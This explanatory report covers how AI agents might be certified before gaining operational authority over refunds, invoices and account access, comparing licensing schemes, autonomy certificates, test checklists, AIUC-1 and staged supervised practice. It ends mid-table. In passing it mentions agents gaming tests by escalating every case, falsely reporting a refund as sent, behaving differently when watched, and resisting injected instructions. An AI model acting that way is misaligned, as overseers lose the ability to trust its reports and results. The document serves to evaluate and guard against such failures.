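# Certifying the Competence of AI Agents Before They Receive Operational Authority

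## What certifying an AI agent for operational work means

Certifying an AI agent means testing whether it can do a particular kind of work and recording the result, so that whoever decides what the agent may do can take it into account. Language models can now send money and open accounts once a developer connects them to a payment system or a staff directory. An organisation that wants an agent to do such work without a person checking every step needs grounds for expecting the agent to do it properly. For human staff, those grounds include a diploma, a probation period and a manager's signature, but software agents have no accepted equivalent. Researchers and private firms have proposed several, and the proposals differ even on what a certificate should attest.

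### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as changing records or sending payments, over several steps. The definition covers a program that looks up a shop order, checks the purchase date and refunds the customer, but not a chatbot that only explains the shop's returns policy.

An *operational function* is a recurring kind of work with its own rules, tools and consequences of error. Refunds and staff account access are separate functions even if one agent handles both, because the rules for one don't apply to the other and mistakes in each have different consequences. *Operational authority* is permission for an agent to take actions with real effects without a person approving each one first. An agent that drafts 200 refunds a day for a clerk to release has no operational authority, however good its drafts are. *Intelligent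 AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing a task into parts, and that someone must be accountable for the outcome.

*Capability* is what an agent can do at least some of the time. *Reliability* is how dependably it succeeds across cases, repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bounded its failures are. An agent that handles 95 in 100 refunds correctly has the capability, but at 400 refunds a day it makes about 20 mistakes. Whether a company can accept that depends on what the mistakes are. Passing 20 easy cases to staff takes some of their time, while paying 20 people who never bought anything loses money and attracts more false claims.

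A *certificate* is a recorded finding that a specified version of an agent met stated requirements under stated conditions. An *authorisation* is the decision to let the agent act. The same certificate can be evidence for different decisions. Suppose a certificate records that an agent processed 1,990 of 2,000 test invoices correctly. One finance director might let the agent start with payments capped at 500 euros, while another might decline because a single invoice at their business can reach a million.

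Human professions make a similar distinction between licensure and certification. The testing specialist Mark Raymond, writing on credentialing examinations, defines licensure as a government agency permitting someone to practise an occupation, and certification as an organisation recognising a person who has voluntarily met its requirements. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, describes both as ways of giving the public evidence that professionals meet certain standards. With AI agents, a company will often be the one granting permission to its own agent. If it also tests the agent, it acts as both certifier and licensor, and it has an interest in the result.

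### One agent, three functions

A company that sells household goods online might want a single agent to take over customer refunds, supplier invoices and staff account access. Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that affect how freely one should delegate it, including criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the outcome) and reversibility (how far one can undo the effects). The company's three functions differ on all of these.

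When handling refunds, the agent can pay someone who has no claim, refuse someone who has one, pay the same claim twice, or give in to a customer who invents a promise from another member of staff. Each sum is small. A count of complaints understates the losses, because a customer the agent wrongly refuses will probably complain, while one it wrongly pays will not.

Supplier invoices are fewer and larger. The agent may pay a forged invoice, pay for goods that never arrived, or send money to a fraudster's account after an email announcing that a supplier has changed banks. Checking is comparatively easy because staff can compare each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, but recovering a payment is much harder. Tomašev and colleagues count executing a financial trade among irreversible tasks and want stricter safeguards for such tasks than for drafting an email.

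The agent manages staff accounts by resetting passwords, opening accounts for new employees and closing those of people who leave. It can hand a password to an impostor, give a warehouse temp the rights of a payroll manager, or leave a dismissed employee's account open. An administrator can revoke access in seconds but cannot take back what an intruder has already copied, so these mistakes are only partly reversible. The damage can also spread into the other two functions, because someone with the right account can alter suppliers' bank details or raise the refund limit.

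### Licensing people and licensing machines

The idea of certifying agents borrows from the way societies admit people to risky work. A new driver passes a theory test, practises beside a supervisor and takes a road test. UMTRI (2015), a white paper from the University of Michigan's Transportation Research Institute, names three things that most driving tests examine: vision, knowledge of the rules, and the physical skills of driving. The armed forces add a signed qualification, and navies keep written lists of what a sailor must demonstrate to earn it. An article in TIME describes how service members complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they receive authority to drive a ship or fire a weapon. Qualification does not settle everything even then. An officer with weapons release authority must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain weapons. (The article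 recommends such qualifications for the people who use AI, and leaves the certification of AI systems aside.)

Vehicle and aircraft engineers have discussed something comparable for machines for at least ten years. In 2018 Missy Cummings, then director of Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Lab, told congressional staff that the pace of driverless-car development should set the pace of its regulation (Duke Today, 2018). The collection *Safe, Autonomous and Intelligent Vehicles* (2019) includes a chapter on adapting human licensing examinations to certify autonomous systems. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government, applied the word "licensure" to military systems that learn. Under the framework, evidence accumulates during development and operation, and an authority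 licenses use only within the parameters that testing identified. IDA compares this with a car, whose commercial roadworthiness certificate does not cover off-road military operations. For an AI agent, the corresponding boundary is its *operating scope*: the tasks, tools, data, limits and conditions for which the certificate holds.

More recently, Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, proposed a driver's test for autonomous vehicles. He told Fortune (2024) that Europe and China already had basic third-party tests, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in these systems than technical checklists do. But a familiar test might reassure people without measuring much of a system's competence.

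*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) turns the analogy into a procedure. Where a human needs a licence for a task, the paper considers how an examiner could assess each quality the licence covers in software. An examiner can test a pilot's physical skill in simulation, but can't test knowledge of the rules with a written exam, because a program can memorise the answers without being able to apply the rules. The examiner must instead either run scenarios in which correct behaviour depends on knowing the rule, or prove formally that certain properties always hold. The procedure also covers the capabilities that licensing assumes people have, the relevant laws (including when breaking a rule is justified), and the interface through which a human would do the job. For the refund agent, this would mean replacing quiz questions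 about the returns policy with cases such as a customer who reported the fault on day 29 of a 30-day window and sent the parcel on day 31.

### Where the analogy breaks

Licensing works for people partly because examiners can leave so much out. Fisher and colleagues give common sense and self-preservation as examples. A flying test does not check whether the pilot wants to stay alive. Similarly, an employer does not check whether an accounts clerk would find it odd to pay one supplier forty times in an afternoon, or would fear dismissal for doing it. Whoever certifies an agent has to write down prohibitions against such actions and test whether the agent follows them. The certifier must also specify how much work the agent has to complete. Fisher and colleagues imagine an automated air traffic controller that prevents conflicts by grounding all aircraft. An invoice agent could similarly earn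 a spotless record by escalating every case to a person.

Driving law partly addresses this gap with an age limit. A short test reveals little about maturity, so a twelve-year-old who drives perfectly and knows every rule still cannot get a licence. Nobody has an equivalent of the age limit for a newly built AI agent.

Human skills also tend to cluster, so a driving examiner can infer a good deal from a half-hour test. A candidate who merges safely onto a motorway almost certainly recognises a stop sign in the rain. An agent's skills need not be linked in this way. It may reconcile a complicated invoice in three currencies and then misread the date on a simple one. Success at processing refunds is therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage account access, and perhaps also that it can process an unusual kind of refund.

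Huan Xu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland, found a related limit in helicopter landings. Xu's work translated the steps that qualified pilots use into discrete specifications and formally verified them. The resulting decision software performed adequately in real-world tests but could not replace human judgement in abnormal conditions, and Xu concludes that any effective certification has to include atypical situations. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a thesis from the same university, shows that existing practice offers little help here. The US Navy clears an aircraft for flight through an engineering process, but qualifying a military pilot is largely a matter of trust. The commanding officer who signs the qualification is trusting the pilot's decisions in those abnormal conditions, and the pilot then bears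 responsibility for the vehicle, which someone else has to take on when there is no pilot.

If a company runs fifty copies of an AI agent that misunderstands the refund policy, all fifty can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's work. One certificate can also cover every copy, as long as they all share the same model, instructions and tools. That condition may not hold for long, because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, while a clerk's competence rarely changes that quickly.

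An examiner can test an AI agent more thoroughly than a human candidate. The examiner can run the agent through thousands of invoices, wipe its memory, run them again, and then change one detail to see what happens. But because the test is so easy to repeat, a developer can also adjust the agent until it passes that particular test, and a pass is then much weaker evidence of how it will handle other invoices.

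Practice also works differently for machines. The Cars.com article *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, who wrote the Michigan white paper, concluded that self-driving vehicles, unlike people, would not benefit from graduated licensing, under which new drivers move step by step to harder conditions. An agent whose model and instructions stay fixed does not improve with experience as a teenager does. Supervised work can still be useful because it lets people find out how good the agent already is.

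### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying an agent's level of autonomy, which is narrower than certifying its competence. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as a choice developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. The five levels are named after the role left to the user; the refund examples in the last column are illustrations.

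| Level | User's role | What the user does | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Summarises the order history for the clerk who handles the claim |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Checks the order while the clerk writes to the customer |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | Works through the claim and asks the clerk how to read an unclear rule |
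| 4 | Approver | Steps in for obstacles and consequential actions | Settles claims and asks for approval above a set amount |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Settles every claim |

Operational authority begins somewhere within level 4. An agent has none if an approver must sign off every payment, but it has a good deal if it can make payments of up to 200 euros without approval.

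The certificate would be a digital document stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and its environment. A third party would issue it. Feng and colleagues mention government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as the evaluator METR, and for-profit companies. The developer would give the issuer a working agent for private testing, together with an "autonomy case". This has the same parts as a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope), but it is meant to show that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private evaluations against those objectives, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could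 read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment could invalidate it.

The proposal includes a procedure for finding an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a success threshold, T, and first runs the agent alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user offers only approvals and rejections, as at level 4, then consultation, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The help it needed determines its level. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent reaches level 5 by succeeding alone. Success alone also doesn't show that an agent will reliably stop and ask when it could carry on, and a certificate that sets a maximum level depends on that.

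The larger gap for the company with the three functions is that an autonomy certificate limits how far the agent acts alone but does not attest that its refunds are correct. Feng and colleagues suggest only that an autonomy case could strengthen a safety case. They also define the user as whoever issues the initial request. For refunds, that would be the customer, whose approval does nothing to protect the company. A usable version would have to count the involvement of the staff responsible for the money. Feng and colleagues propose these certificates but report no trial of them.

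### The position in late 2026

As of October 2026, there is no accepted standard for the competence of AI agents. Organisations can choose among voluntary commercial schemes, such as AIUC-1, and research proposals. A few bodies are trying supervised practice on real cases, as in Utah's pilot for prescription renewals.

The broadest statement of principle came from a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026. The consensus that followed in July drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and academics, and sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of these, "validated deployment", is that the criteria for testing and releasing an agent should match its autonomy, its range of capabilities and the sensitivity of its field. Developers should build the test environments and grading methods. The organisations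 that deploy an agent should decide how much autonomy to grant, and under what conditions to widen or restrict it. Outside evaluators should check independently, in realistic and changing settings, that the agent meets the criteria. The contributors want agents to be reassessed throughout their operation, rather than approved only once before release.

They also acknowledge that the testing and deployment stage has fewer established technical practices than the other stages of an agent's life. The principle makes the company responsible for setting its own criteria for refunds, invoices and account access, and it doesn't include a pass mark for any of them.

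## Checklists of what the agent must be able to do

A company that must set its own criteria for a refund agent can start by listing what the agent must be able to do, then test each item and have someone sign for the result. Armed forces and hospitals have used such lists for years, with mixed success. The lists for AI agents have so far come from researchers, policy bodies and companies that sell certification.

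### The naval model

The US Navy qualifies sailors through its Personnel Qualification Standards (PQS), booklets that list what a sailor must know and do to stand watch at a particular post, such as lookout or helm. Each booklet has a fundamentals section on theory and safety, a systems section on the equipment, and a watchstation section on the tasks the trainee must perform at the post. An older, undated edition of the *Surface Force Training Manual* makes these standards mandatory wherever the Navy has published them. Ships may write their own lists for other work.

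The manual strictly limits who may sign off an item. This person, called the qualifier, is normally a petty officer already qualified for that post or for one that supervises it. The commanding officer appoints each qualifier by name, in writing, and lists the posts that person may sign for. The commanding officer or a designee must also sign the final qualification, and may base the decision on recommendations, an examination, a board or direct observation. Ships must run spot checks of sailors' actual knowledge as well as their paperwork.

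When nobody aboard can sign, for example because the equipment is new, the commanding officer may appoint a qualifier based on background and experience. A company with its first refund agent is in much the same position, since none of its staff has examined one before.

A contributor to the US Naval Institute's USNI Blog complained that many items lack a measurable standard. For the item on plotting a ship's position by radar, the trainee must explain the steps and then "satisfactorily perform this task" three times. Assessors could disagree about what "satisfactorily" means. The contributor's remedy comes from the Navy's own guide to writing courses, which divides a learning objective into a condition (the circumstances), a behaviour (what the trainee does) and a standard (how well).

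The Navy had already tried this in a revision that began in 2008, which required the trainee, on a ship or in a simulator, to plot at least three radar ranges and bearings from charted objects. The position had to lie within 25 yards of the evaluator's in coastal waters, or within 0.1 nautical miles in the open ocean. A 2018 revision restored the old wording. The author links such vagueness to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which sailors on loan from another ship held qualifications but fell short of what the situation required. This is one writer's reading of the accident, and the post doesn't compare sailors who qualified under the two versions.

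To apply a measurable standard like the rewritten item, the evaluator must plot the position too, so that there is something to measure the trainee's answer against. Similarly, to examine an agent on refunds, someone must work out the right decision in each test case before the agent sees it.

### Building a list for refunds

The operating scope comes first because it determines which cases belong in the test. The household-goods company might limit its agent to refunds of up to 200 euros on orders from its own website, paid to the card the customer used. The agent could read orders and parcel tracking, send refunds and write to customers, but could not change bank details. A person would handle business customers and claims that mention an injury.

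Each duty then has to be written as an act that an examiner can observe. "Refunds the price the customer paid, after any discount" is a better item than "Treats customers fairly", because two examiners could watch the same case and disagree about whether the agent was fair. The examiner should check the payment ledger as well as the conversation, because a language model can tell a customer that it has sent a refund when it has not.

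The table applies the Navy's formula of condition, behaviour and standard to six items. The cases and numbers are illustrations.

| Item | Condition | What the agent must do | Standard | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid claim | The order exists and the parcel came back on time | Refund the price paid to the original card | Right sum in at least 95 of 100 claims; an escalated claim counts as a miss | No |
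| 2. Borderline date | The customer reports a fault within a day of the deadline, on either side | Apply the date rule in the returns policy | Same decision as two experienced clerks in at least 38 of 40 claims | No |
| 3. Part of an order | The customer returns one article from a discounted set | Work out the share of the price that is due | Right to the cent in at least 38 of 40 claims | No |
| 4. Refusal | The claimant never bought the article, or cites a promise that appears in no record | Send no money, give the reason and explain how to appeal | No payment in 50 claims | Yes |
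| 5. Escalation | The claim exceeds 200 euros, mentions an injury or conflicts with the records | Send no money, make no promise and pass the case to staff with a summary | All 50 claims reach the right person | Yes |
| 6. Missing confirmation | The payment system stops responding just after the agent sends a refund | Check the ledger before sending anything again | No double payment in 30 claims | Yes |

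A pass rule turns these results into a decision. The simplest rule requires, say, 95 per cent of all results to be correct. Suppose the agent pays 10 of the 50 false claimants in item 4 and gets everything else right. It passes with 300 correct results out of 310, or 96.8 per cent. But it pays one in five people who invent a purchase, and other people would hear about it. Under a stricter rule, the agent must meet the standard for every item separately. A company might also combine the two rules, so that good results on item 2 can make up for a slightly weak item 3, but the agent fails if it misses the standard on any critical item.

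The items also have to balance one another, so that an agent can't pass by taking the same action on every claim. An agent that escalated every claim would have a perfect record on item 5, and one that refused every claim would never pay a fraudster, but both would fail item 1. Even a perfect score on a critical item leaves some doubt, because an agent that fails on average once in 50 claims has more than a one-in-three chance of handling 50 without a failure.

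The company can borrow the Navy's rule that whoever signs must be able to do the job. A senior refunds clerk could sign each item, with the test case numbers and agent version next to the signature. The developer should not sign, because they have an interest in the result. Someone else, perhaps the finance director, would then decide whether to authorise the agent.

### Generating the cases from regulations

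A list that staff write by hand covers only the failures they thought of. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose to generate test cases from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts, measures and regulations. The scheme begins with an "operational envelope", their version of an operating scope, which has five parts:

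- The permission boundary (Π) lists the actions the agent may take.
- The domain scope (Σ) lists the subjects it may reason about.
- The safety properties (Φ) are rules that must hold every time the agent runs.
- The governance constraints (Γ) are the regulations that bind its decisions.
- The autonomy level (Λ) runs from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone and reports afterwards.

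One example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file the required reports and escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan. One of its safety rules is that it must never tell a customer it has reported them. The agent complies with its envelope only if every step of a run stays within the permitted actions and subjects and breaks none of the rules.

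A program then goes through the ontology in three passes. For each regulation, it writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, the program adds cases just above and below it. For the refund agent's 200-euro limit, it would add claims for 199 and 201 euros. For each business measure, it writes cases that ask the agent to calculate or interpret the figure. For each permitted action, it writes attacks, such as hidden instructions, requests for confidential data or attempts to persuade the agent to bypass a compliance check. Finally, it removes duplicates.

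The agent would run through these cases in a simulation, and a language model would judge its responses. The resulting trust certificate records the envelope, the cases, the results, a verdict and the time, with a digital signature that ties it to one version of the agent's code, model and ontology. The verdict depends on the overall pass rate:

| Pass rate | Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
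| 95 per cent or more | Approved | The agent may go into service |
| From 80 to just under 95 per cent | Conditional | A senior person must review it first |
| Below 80 per cent | Rejected | The system blocks it |

Because this rule is a simple total, it would approve the refund agent that paid ten false claimants, even if "never pay someone without a purchase" were one of its safety properties. The envelope treats a single breach as non-compliance, while the verdict counts it as one failed case among hundreds. Tuan and Sanyal describe an incident at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screening new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If the two misses were in addition to the 27, the agent scored 93 per cent, close to approval, but the bank would still have been liable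 for both misses.

The paper evaluates how well the method writes test cases, but leaves open whether a certificate predicts good work. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of prompting a language model to write cases. One gave it only the agent's role and industry, one added a grid of customer types and situations, one added loose excerpts from the ontology, and one supplied the structured ontology. They used each approach to generate three sets of 30 cases for each of five combinations of industry and country, covering the United States and Vietnam, for a total of 1,800 cases. They checked the sets against 125 requirements drawn from laws and regulations.

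Cases written with the structured ontology covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, a statistically significant improvement over the 33.1 per cent covered with the grid of customer types. Coverage was 45 per cent with the loose excerpts and 41 per cent with the bare prompt, and the ontology's lead over these two could be chance after correction for multiple comparisons. When two other language models wrote the cases, the ontology again beat the grid, although its coverage fell to 40.3 per cent with one model and 30.1 per cent with the other.

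Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as wrong thresholds and missing regulations. In the main experiment, running the cases from the ontology exposed 40 per cent of these faults, the lowest share of the four methods. With the other two models, it exposed 51 and 56 per cent. A test that misses about half the known faults is a weak basis for approval. The certificate's rules also require the cases to cover 95 per cent of the applicable regulations, roughly twice what the best method covered.

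Much of the scheme exists only as a design. The program that would run the simulations, the gate that would block rejected agents, and fully automatic generation from the ontology are all proposals. The current platform uses templates that people curate by hand. The two pass marks are illustrative, and no evidence yet links them to incidents in service. No agent in the pilot reached 95 per cent. The same language model judged all the cases and wrote a third of them, and one author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. The paper discloses all of this and recommends that outside experts check the requirements.

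### A profile for authorisation

A list of test items does not specify who may widen the agent's powers or what happens after an incident. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, covers such questions in a single document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one use of an agent, so the company would need separate ones for refunds, invoices and account access. The profile has seven sections, and the refund entries below are illustrations.

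| Section | What it records | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and a named owner | Website refunds up to 200 euros; the head of customer service is the owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, systems, data and jurisdictions | Order database, payment system, customers in three countries |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What is permitted, conditional or prohibited, and who approves serious actions | Larger refunds need a supervisor; changes to bank details are prohibited |
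| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to section C | The payment system rejects any refund above 200 euros |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the evidence needed to widen authority | Results for the six items; conditions for a 300-euro limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent did, what went wrong and what changed | Every payment with its reason; every change of model |
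| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates and events that trigger a new review | Signatures of the owner and the risk manager |

Each section has a completion test. Section C is complete only when every action with serious consequences has a checkpoint and a named approver. Section E is complete when the version of the agent about to enter service has met the thresholds for its level of risk, with results that hold up across repeated runs. The owner and a separate "accountable risk owner" must sign before the agent goes live. Any expansion of its authority requires new evidence and new signatures.

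Section D adds safeguards that don't depend on the agent's abilities. If the payment system rejects every refund above 200 euros, the company doesn't have to trust the agent to respect that limit. Staff still have to test the block, but this is an ordinary software test with a yes-or-no answer. The block can't check whether a customer's story is true, so items 2 and 4 still depend on the agent's judgement. The World Economic Forum also rules out relying only on AI to verify safety at any critical boundary, so a certificate whose only examiner is a language model would not qualify.

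The profile lets each organisation set its own thresholds. A company could complete all seven sections with an easy test in section E, and its paperwork would look the same as if the test were hard. The playbook is based on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and it describes faster deployment and lower risk as intended outcomes.

### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

Companies can already buy a certificate under AIUC-1, a voluntary standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A control is a safeguard that the company selling the agent must have in place, such as a restriction on which tools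 the agent can use.

According to the accredited auditor Schellman, certification testing begins once the vendor has closed any gaps in its controls. AIUC tests the agent with realistic attacks, checking for false statements, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. BSI, the British standards body, also carries out the part of this audit that covers policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. The audit recurs every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

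According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the automated tests draw on more than 5,000 attack scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. Mindgard sells testing for AI agents and has an interest in the standard's success, but it points out that AIUC has not published what happens to a certificate when an agent fails a quarterly test. A buyer relying on the certificate would want to know whether it lapses immediately or after a period for repairs.

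For the refund company, AIUC-1 would be evidence that an agent resists manipulation and that its vendor has sensible safeguards. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the certificate shows that an organisation has implemented and tested its risk-management controls. A certified agent can still misread the company's rule on borderline dates. The certificate may not even cover the agent the company uses. The standard does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser notes, so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data. He advises buyers to ask which versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, whereas Mindgard maintains that the safety controls require adversarial tests.

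The most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns money when agents qualify has a reason to make qualifying easy. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser, which removes one source of bias. But AIUC runs the technical tests, so Schellman's independence doesn't extend to them.

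AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and that insurers can require particular precautions. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, that nobody buys the insurance if a standard is too strict, and the insurer pays for the failures if it is too lax. The founders point to Philadelphia in 1752, where Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company drew up building rules and inspected houses because it had to pay when they burned down.

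The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that a partner company issues the policies and pays the claims. If so, AIUC would earn a commission, part of which may depend on low losses. It would lose income if certified agents did badly, but it would not bear the losses as Franklin's company did. Premiums also arrive before claims, so a lax standard could be profitable for some time.

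Even an insurer that bore every loss would have little reason to look for some kinds of error. If the refund agent denies valid refunds, the company keeps the money and has no loss to claim on its insurance. An insurer would therefore have more reason to test items 4 and 6 on the refund list than item 1. The conflict of interest does not show that AIUC's tests are weak. Outsiders could judge the tests from published failure rates, or from repeat tests by someone with no stake in the insurance.

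### A test of the finished application

On 14 October 2026, BSI announced a performance assessment for large language models, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The assessment examines a finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, and not only the underlying model. This is closer to what the refund company needs to know, because a good model will make bad decisions if its instructions contain an outdated returns policy.

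The available measures are the correctness of answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. All of them assess what an application writes, and the announcement's examples are chatbots, search-based assistants and summarising tools. An agent could explain the returns policy correctly to a customer and then pay the refund twice, and a test of its answers would not reveal the error. Customers receive an evaluation of strengths and weaknesses to use in their own decisions. A separate BSI scheme leads to a certificate and a quality mark, but it assesses how a developer manages a product's risks, so a company could hold the certificate without anyone having measured how often its product is right.

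### What a tick proves

A tick on a checklist records that someone accepted the evidence for an item, but not whether that evidence was a written policy, a working safeguard or a set of decisions the examiner watched. Even a tick based on observed decisions helps predict the agent's future work only if the test cases resemble that work.

The best-known evidence on whether completed checklists go with better results comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team works through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, roughly half treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist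 and half after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

Ontario later required its hospitals to report whether they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance. Complications barely changed. The results are compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, but they rule out a drop close to the near-halving reported in 2009.

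Some of the difference may come from the studies themselves. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and their staff knew researchers were watching. There was no comparison group, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed. Death rates also started higher at these hospitals, especially those in poorer countries, which left more room for improvement than in Ontario, where many of the operations carried little risk.

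Hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the 2009 study, local teams trained the staff, and observers recorded whether staff took basic precautions. The share of patients who received all six tracked precautions rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Ontario had no province-wide training programme, and its hospitals reported their own compliance as nearly complete. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that staff had not really been using the checklist. Staff could tick a box without having the conversation it was meant to record. The Ontario study can't confirm this because it had no observers in the operating rooms, but the explanation fits both sets of results.

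The surgical list prompts people during their work, while a list for an agent records a test done before the work begins. People can fill in either list without doing what it describes, and pressure to report full compliance makes this more likely. A clerk with 310 refund cases to check and a launch date on Monday may sign off on the last hundred without reading them. The Navy's spot checks offer a partial remedy. Someone other than the clerk could draw ten signed cases at random from each item on the list, compare the agent's decisions with the payment ledger, and withdraw the signature for any item where they don't match.

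## Supervised practice before independent authority

A refund agent that passes a checklist of 310 prepared claims may still do worse at work, because real customers describe their problems badly, attach the wrong photograph and change their story halfway through. *Supervised practice* is work on real or realistic cases in which a person checks the agent's decisions before or soon after they take effect. It brings the test closer to the job, but it exposes some customers or patients to the agent's mistakes. Utah has been running a trial of supervised practice with prescription renewals since around the start of 2026 and has published some early results.

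### Five stages of practice

An organisation can hand over work in five stages: observation, shadow operation, proposals that a person approves, action with later review of every case, and action with review of a sample.

During observation, the agent only reads. The household-goods company might give it a month of refund claims with the clerks' decisions and reasons. This record shows how the clerks decide claims, including their bad habits, but not how the agent would. Customers can't lose money at this stage, but the agent sees their names, addresses and complaints, so the company needs a lawful basis for showing it the files.

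In *shadow operation*, the agent decides each claim alongside a clerk, but only the clerk's decision takes effect. The company can examine every disagreement, some of which will turn out to be the clerk's mistake. Customers face almost no risk as long as the agent's payment tool is really disconnected. But the company can't see how the agent would respond to the results of its own actions. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the broken lamp and the clerk did not, nobody learns what the agent would have done with the photograph. Shadow operation also can't test whether the agent would pay twice if the payment system stopped responding after a refund, because the agent never sends one.

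At the approval stage, the agent prepares a refund and a clerk accepts, changes or rejects it. The company can record the proposal, the clerk's answer and how long the clerk took. A mistake the clerk overlooks can still harm a customer. The record also can't show what the clerk would have decided without seeing the proposal, and a clerk who reads "refund 84 euros, article arrived broken" may look for reasons to agree.

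An agent first gains operational authority when it sends refunds itself and a clerk checks them all the next morning. The record now includes how customers reply and whether payments go through. But mistakes take effect before the clerk sees them, and at 400 refunds a day a misread policy can produce hundreds of wrong payments overnight. The delay is more dangerous with invoices and account access, where mistakes are harder to undo. Next-day review also misses problems that emerge later, such as a misdirected payment discovered only when the supplier sends a reminder after six weeks.

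In the last stage, the clerk checks only a share of the agent's actions. If the clerk checks a random 5 per cent, the first wrong payment the clerk sees will be, on average, the agent's twentieth. The company depends on complaints to find errors in the other 95 per cent, and complaints rarely reveal overpayments. The selection should also be unpredictable, in case the agent behaves differently when it can tell that someone is checking.

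### The Digital Apprentice

An organisation also needs a rule for moving an agent from one stage to the next. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose one in which the agent holds autonomy skill by skill. The refund agent might settle ordinary claims alone while a clerk still approves every refusal. Weber and Taneja, who work at the software company Pheo, define four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
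|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Reads records of people at work and produces no output | Guides what the agent infers |
| L0, sandbox | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produces outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
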